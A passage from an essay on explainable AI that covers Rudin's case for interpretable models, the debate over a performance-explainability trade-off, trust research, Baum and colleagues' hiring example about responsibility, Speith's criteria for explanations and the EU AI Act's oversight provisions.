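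Even a surrogate that predicts the same outputs as a model may use different features. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well by using race, and a defendant would receive a false explanation of the prediction.

Rudin also calls it a myth that understandable models are necessarily less accurate. With structured data and meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, because it could then correct the data.

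Rudin also cites COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would probably be understandable if its owner published it.

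Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that making a model perform better necessarily makes it less explainable, but only for *some* real-world tasks. Engineers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language, with disappointing results, until neural networks learned better ones from data. The learned features are probably too numerous and intricate for a simple model.

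They also think Rudin underestimates post-hoc methods, especially model-specific ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat-map methods respond to the features relevant to a class. Some, including Grad-CAM, passed, and others failed. So engineers can check methods for fidelity instead of rejecting them all, although a heat map from a method that passes may still leave out a minor feature that reveals bias.

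Rudin's most general argument is that if many models perform almost equally well on a task (a large "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably simple. Crook and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that these sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. Finding a simple model may also take far too long, since even finding an optimal decision tree is computationally hard. But that difficulty concerns only the worst case, and the algorithm behind the three-rule model found the best rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

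Crook and colleagues therefore add time to the trade-off. In a fixed amount of time, a team has to give up some explainability for performance, or the reverse, but with more time it may improve both. Strictly, a team has to choose between them only if it has already made the most of its time, since a badly built model can usually improve in both. Including time still makes comparisons fairer. If one team spends a year designing features for a simple model, another should get a year to investigate how an opaque one works.

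They suggest choosing between the options by weighting performance and explainability according to the risks, with explainability perhaps mattering more in court and performance more in medicine. This weighting treats explainability as a single quantity, but Speith's earlier definition with Chazette and Brunotte would require a separate score for each addressee.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin allows that some high-stakes tasks may need an opaque model, but had not come across one, and Crook and colleagues accept that high stakes justify spending more time on explainability. The clearest cases for the trade-off involve images and language, whereas a loan application is a table of meaningful features. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off for tabular data. The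 bank should therefore try an understandable model first, and use a network only if it is substantially better.

### Language models

Speith's review appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and later taxonomies cover language models. One of them, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), sorts explanation methods by the architecture of the model they explain. Encoder-only models turn a text into an internal representation, and researchers explain them by analysing how the words in the text influence one another. Decoder-only models, which most chatbots use, generate text piece by piece, and researchers often study them by varying the prompt. Encoder-decoder models do both, and researchers can trace how information passes from the encoder to the decoder.

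In Speith's scheme, this is a finer division of applicability. It helps an engineer rule out methods that will not work on a given model, but it puts methods for most of today's chatbots in the same group.

Speith's review classifies neither the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer nor mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. Applying his dimensions to either is therefore an extrapolation. Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc and model-specific, and it leverages structure. Its scope is less clear, since explaining a group of neurons that detects sarcasm covers more than one output but less than the whole model. A description of what those neurons do also fits none of his three categories of result, which are surrogate models, lists of important input features and examples.

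The scheme could accommodate it with a new category, and one of the eleven papers already contained a candidate. Samek and Müller distinguish explanations of what a network has learned, such as the role of single neurons, from explanations of individual predictions. Speith adopted their classification of methods but not this distinction.

A model's stated reasoning is harder to classify. Its scope is local and its output format is textual, or perhaps "arguments". But the model is not ante-hoc, because its network remains opaque, and the reasoning is not post-hoc in the usual sense, because the model writes it before giving the answer. The reasoning fits no category under functioning, since no method extracts anything from the network.

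If the bank used such a model, the written reasoning might cite an applicant's debts even though the postcode had made the difference. *Chain-of-thought is not explainability*, a paper cited in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), states this objection in its title. Whether the bank can pass the reasoning on to applicants depends on the reasoning's fidelity, the dimension that Speith left optional.

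## Trust, responsibility and human oversight

Many people who call for explainable AI hope that explanations will make others trust it. A bank, for example, may expect that explaining its model's refusals will reduce complaints and make loan officers more willing to rely on the model. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many of them simply assumed that explainability builds trust. The evidence that the papers did offer left it unclear when explanations have this effect.

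In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer, Speith and three colleagues call this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis. They accept that some explanations raise trust but reject the hypothesis as a general rule. In one experiment they cite, too much information eroded trust, and in another, explanations either made no difference or reduced it.

They suggest three reasons why an explanation may not increase trust. People may already trust the system completely, they may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault. In the last case, trust ought to fall, and the explanation is useful because it lowers it. For example, a loan officer who learns that the model marks applicants down for their postcode should rely on it less.

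### Trust and trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A judge may trust a racist system for assessing defendants, while an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works perfectly well. By their definition, a system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context exactly when:

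- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the stakeholder would be justified in believing this, if they came to believe it.

"Works properly" is deliberately vague, because a hiring system has to be fair even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. Condition (b) has the odd consequence that the same cancer detection system can be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. In a later interview, Speith used "trustworthiness" more simply, to mean a system's actual reliability.

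Under the stricter definition, an accurate explanation can supply the justification that (b) requires, but a long record of correct diagnoses might justify the oncologist's belief just as well. The definition therefore supports the claim that explanations *can* contribute to trustworthiness, which is all Kästner and colleagues need, but it does not make them necessary. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) defend a closer link by connecting the justification for trusting a medical AI system with how much its users need to monitor it.

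Kästner and colleagues advise engineers to aim for trustworthiness before trust. Engineers have more control over trustworthiness, whereas trust also depends on advertising, past experience and what a person's friends think. An untrustworthy system used in court will do more harm than a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust in a system that works is also likely to last longer, because the system will disappoint people less often. These arguments will not persuade a company that just wants more customers, and Kästner and colleagues admit that explanations may not help such a company.

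### Evidence on explanations and trust

Empty explanations can also raise trust. Speith and Steffen discuss this problem in the interview, where Speith cites a 2019 study by Eiband, Buschek, Kremer and Hussmann of "placebic" explanations, which offer no real insight into how a system works but may still lead people to trust it more. Speith concluded that what matters is whether people trust a system for the right reasons. If a good explanation can lower trust and an empty one can raise it, a bank that asks customers how much they trust its model learns little about the quality of its explanations.

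Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.22. This is weak by their own scale, although they sometimes call it moderate. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared).

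The studies behind this average also differed widely in their results. A rough calculation from Atf and Lewis's figures suggests that the true correlation in a new setting could lie between about 0 and 0.4. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and what people say about their trust may not match how they act. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these yielded correlations. Atf and Lewis also focused on non-generative AI, so their result may not hold for chatbots.

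The correlation's main limitation is that it does not show whether the people who trusted a system more were right to do so. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, distinguishes between using explanations to indicate that an output is correct and using them to expose one that is wrong. Research on whether explanations "increase trust" concentrates on the first use.

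There is some evidence on the second. Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME helped people identify wrong classifications and improve the classifier. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations of a model that checks claims about COVID-19 raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. They see a danger of over-reliance on incorrect information, but this may be a misreading, because people were right to trust the model if it correctly labelled those claims false. A better experiment would mix correct and incorrect outputs, as in the improved trial for the hospital's diagnosis system.

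### Who is responsible for rejecting April?

Suppose that a hiring system is biased against Black women and recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. Herbert, the manager who makes the final decision, follows the recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use this case to argue that explanations are often the best way to ensure that somebody is responsible for such a decision. The four authors, including Speith, share first authorship. Their argument runs as follows:

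1. Somebody should be responsible for a wrong like this, in the sense that April can fittingly blame them. The prospect of blame encourages care, and April deserves an apology from someone. Otherwise she is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though people built and used the system that harmed her.
2. If the system decides alone, there may be no such person. Many people contributed to it, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output, and they may even have built the least biased system possible.
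3. A person should therefore make the final decision.
4. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour is not directly responsible for the electrocution.
5. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. But the system is accredited and gives no explanation, so he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, and he is not responsible for doing so.
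6. With an explanation, he could know it, or at least suspect it. If the system gave great weight to April's college and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black.

Herbert's position is worse when the system's ranking differs from his own. Suppose he had already placed April among the top three applicants for her work experience, her grades at Yale and a useful foreign language, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice to keep or drop April is arbitrary.

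Baum and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. If Herbert and an unexplained system agree, its advice is pointless, and if they disagree, its advice undermines the responsibility that Herbert was there to bear. The first half seems too strong. A second opinion that agrees with Herbert's can reasonably make him more confident, and one that disagrees can prompt him to reread April's file. Baum and colleagues concede that past performance may sometimes settle whom to believe, but a system's record is hard to establish in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

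They also allow exceptions. A self-driving car may have no time to give an explanation before a crash, and a film recommendation matters too little to justify the effort. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) proposes that people can also avoid the need for explainability by not using AI in ways that leave them merely checking its outputs. In other roles, even an opaque system could support a high-risk decision that people can still explain.

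### What Herbert needs to know

Baum and colleagues recommend reason explanations, which give the considerations the system counted for or against a recommendation and the weight it gave each. Herbert can then find the source of his disagreement with the system. If he and the system have different information about April's work experience, he can check her CV. If they have the same information but weigh it differently, he has to decide which weighing is better.

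In their most complicated version of the case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts the degree in April's favour and treats the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, a man of low moral character, likes the bribe because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. Once he sees how the system used the bribe, he can reconsider or overrule it. Either way, he knows what he is doing and April can hold him responsible.

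The authors think a counterfactual explanation would help Herbert less. If he is told that the system would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale, he cannot tell whether the bribe merely cancelled out the degree or also counted against April.

But a second counterfactual could settle this. In an invented example, April would score 60 with neither the degree nor the bribe, and 70 with an honest degree. Her actual score is 60 if the bribe only cancels the degree, and lower, perhaps 50, if the bribe also counts against her. Removing the bribe alone gives 70 in both cases, but removing the degree as well leaves the 60 unchanged and raises the 50 to 60. A few well-chosen counterfactuals may therefore give Herbert much of the information that a reason explanation would.

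### Are they the system's real reasons?

All of this fails if the reasons Herbert receives are not the ones that produced the output. If a ranking depended on race and he was afterwards given a plausible explanation about work experience, he would understand the ranking no better than before and would probably be more confident.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have no reasoning process at all, or one that nobody can access, or one too complicated for people to grasp. They reply that explanations of human actions also simplify far more complex processes but are still useful. They suggest that engineers could build a simpler system that behaves like the original for similar applicants, much as LIME does, and read the reasons from that. If there is no reasoning to approximate, engineers could interpret the system's behaviour from outside. This suggestion is hard to reconcile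 with their own requirement that a reason explanation give the information that actually contributed to the output, without confabulation.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison between explanations of AI decisions and the reasons people give for their own. When people give a reason, they often hold themselves to it afterwards. A recruiter who says he values experience has some motive to go by experience next time, but an explanation produced for a hiring model has no such effect on the model's later decisions.

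Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects directly to Baum and colleagues. On one view, an agent's reasons are among the causes of its action or its dispositions to act, but it is unclear how such states in an opaque model could amount to taking something to *favour* a decision. On another view, a reason explanation shows why the decision looked good to the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks opaque models do not meet the requirements of either view, that talk of their reasons may lead users to rely on them too much, and that causal explanations would be more appropriate.

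Speith and three colleagues defend the opposite position. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues begin from the idea that people rely on AI systems because they perform well, and argue that it can be right to explain an output by the system's own reasons. Because this argument rests on good performance, it is likely to be least convincing where a system fails, which is where April most needs an explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) is more technical and uses a formal theory of reasons to interpret the networks themselves, though it presents this as a first step.

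Herbert needs to know which facts about April changed the ranking and in what direction. He could learn this from an accurate causal explanation, without an answer to the philosophical question of whether the system has reasons. The accuracy of the explanation matters more to him than that question.

### Three criteria for a good explanation

In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022) and in the dissertation, Speith argues for three criteria:

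- **Comprehensibility:** people can understand the information.
- **Fidelity:** the information may leave out details but must not misrepresent the model.
- **Assessability:** the information allows someone to judge whether a particular desideratum, such as fairness, is satisfied.

An explanation can be clear and accurate but irrelevant, so assessability is needed alongside comprehensibility and fidelity. Speith argues that trustworthiness depends on all three criteria, but derives only comprehensibility and assessability from the need for responsibility. Herbert's case suggests that responsibility also requires fidelity.

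Chapter 10 of the dissertation rates nine methods. A plus is a good rating, a minus a bad one, and a question mark means that Speith found no data:

| Method | Comprehensibility | Fidelity | Assessability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | + | − | + |
| LIME | + | −− | + |
| Vanilla backpropagation | −− | + | − |
| Guided backpropagation | − | − | − |
| Integrated Gradients | − | ? | − |
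| SmoothGrad | + | ? | − |
| Grad-CAM | + | + | − |
| TCAV | + | + | ++ |
| Feature visualization | − | + | −− |

Change impact analysis produces counterfactual explanations. LIME gets the lowest mark for fidelity because it ignores the model's internals and researchers found many implementations unstable. The five methods from vanilla backpropagation to Grad-CAM highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the classification, but do badly on assessability. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues added captions to photos, sometimes wrong ones, such as "cucumber" on a picture of a cab. Four of the five methods highlighted the caption to some extent even when the captions were random, so people could hardly use these methods to judge whether a classification made sense.

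TCAV fares best because users can ask about a concept they care about, such as gender. However, they need to know which layers of the network to test, so it is poorly suited to laypeople. Feature visualization generates images that strongly activate chosen neurons, but these images usually reveal nothing about fairness or any other desideratum.

The ratings are Speith's own judgements, based on other people's experiments and on theoretical arguments, and mostly concern images. Some are hard to reconcile. LIME gets a plus for assessability, but if it misrepresents the model, it is a poor basis for judging whether the model is fair. A single mark for fidelity may also be too coarse. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) constructs three explanations of one output and proves that any two of three common criteria rank some pair of these explanations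 in opposite orders.

The low mark for LIME also weakens the reply that Speith and colleagues gave about Herbert, since they proposed LIME as a model for producing reasons. The dissertation contains an argument against inferring reasons from behaviour. Kant's merchant is honest because he fears for his reputation, but a merchant who was honest out of duty would behave the same way. It would help to vary the circumstances, for instance by watching the merchant with customers who could never expose him. But Speith doubts that anyone could try every relevant input, and he thinks several explanations might fit the results even if someone did.

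### Explainability and machine ethics

Herbert's system only advises, but machine ethics also covers machines that act. In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) asks whether giving such machines moral constraints is worth the risks. The constraints may make it harder to tell who is responsible for what a machine does. They may also weaken human agency, because people have less need to become competent themselves if a machine keeps correcting their moral mistakes.

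Speith's first answer is that machines need not be moral agents as humans are. Since people will deploy them anyway, making their behaviour even slightly more acceptable is already worthwhile. The second answer is explainability, because explanations can help developers find faulty moral constraints, help others attribute responsibility and let people regain control of a situation.

In an example from the dissertation, a care robot enters a patient's room, detects that the patient needs resuscitation, and leaves. It looks broken or callous, but it left because its battery would almost certainly have run out before it finished, while it could still reach the charging station. Someone who knows this can judge whether the robot acted acceptably, and can also ask why it set out with so little power. In Speith's proposed design, the explanation would come from the same graph of arguments that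 produced the decision, which is good for fidelity. However, laypeople could not read the graph, and translating it for them would lose some detail.

The 2024 paper is a short extended abstract, and its claim about agency is its least developed part. An explanation restores control only to people who have the time and authority to act on it. A machine that always explains its moral advice well might also leave people with even less practice in working out moral questions for themselves.

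### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

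Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision that significantly affects them on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all three articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. Employers and banks should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

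These provisions come close to what Baum and colleagues want, since Herbert would have to be able to interpret the ranking and overrule it. But Article 14 does not explicitly require the system to give him its reasons for ranking April low. April has a right to have the employer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If Herbert never learned why the system ranked her low, the employer could describe both and still be unable to tell her whether her race had made the difference.
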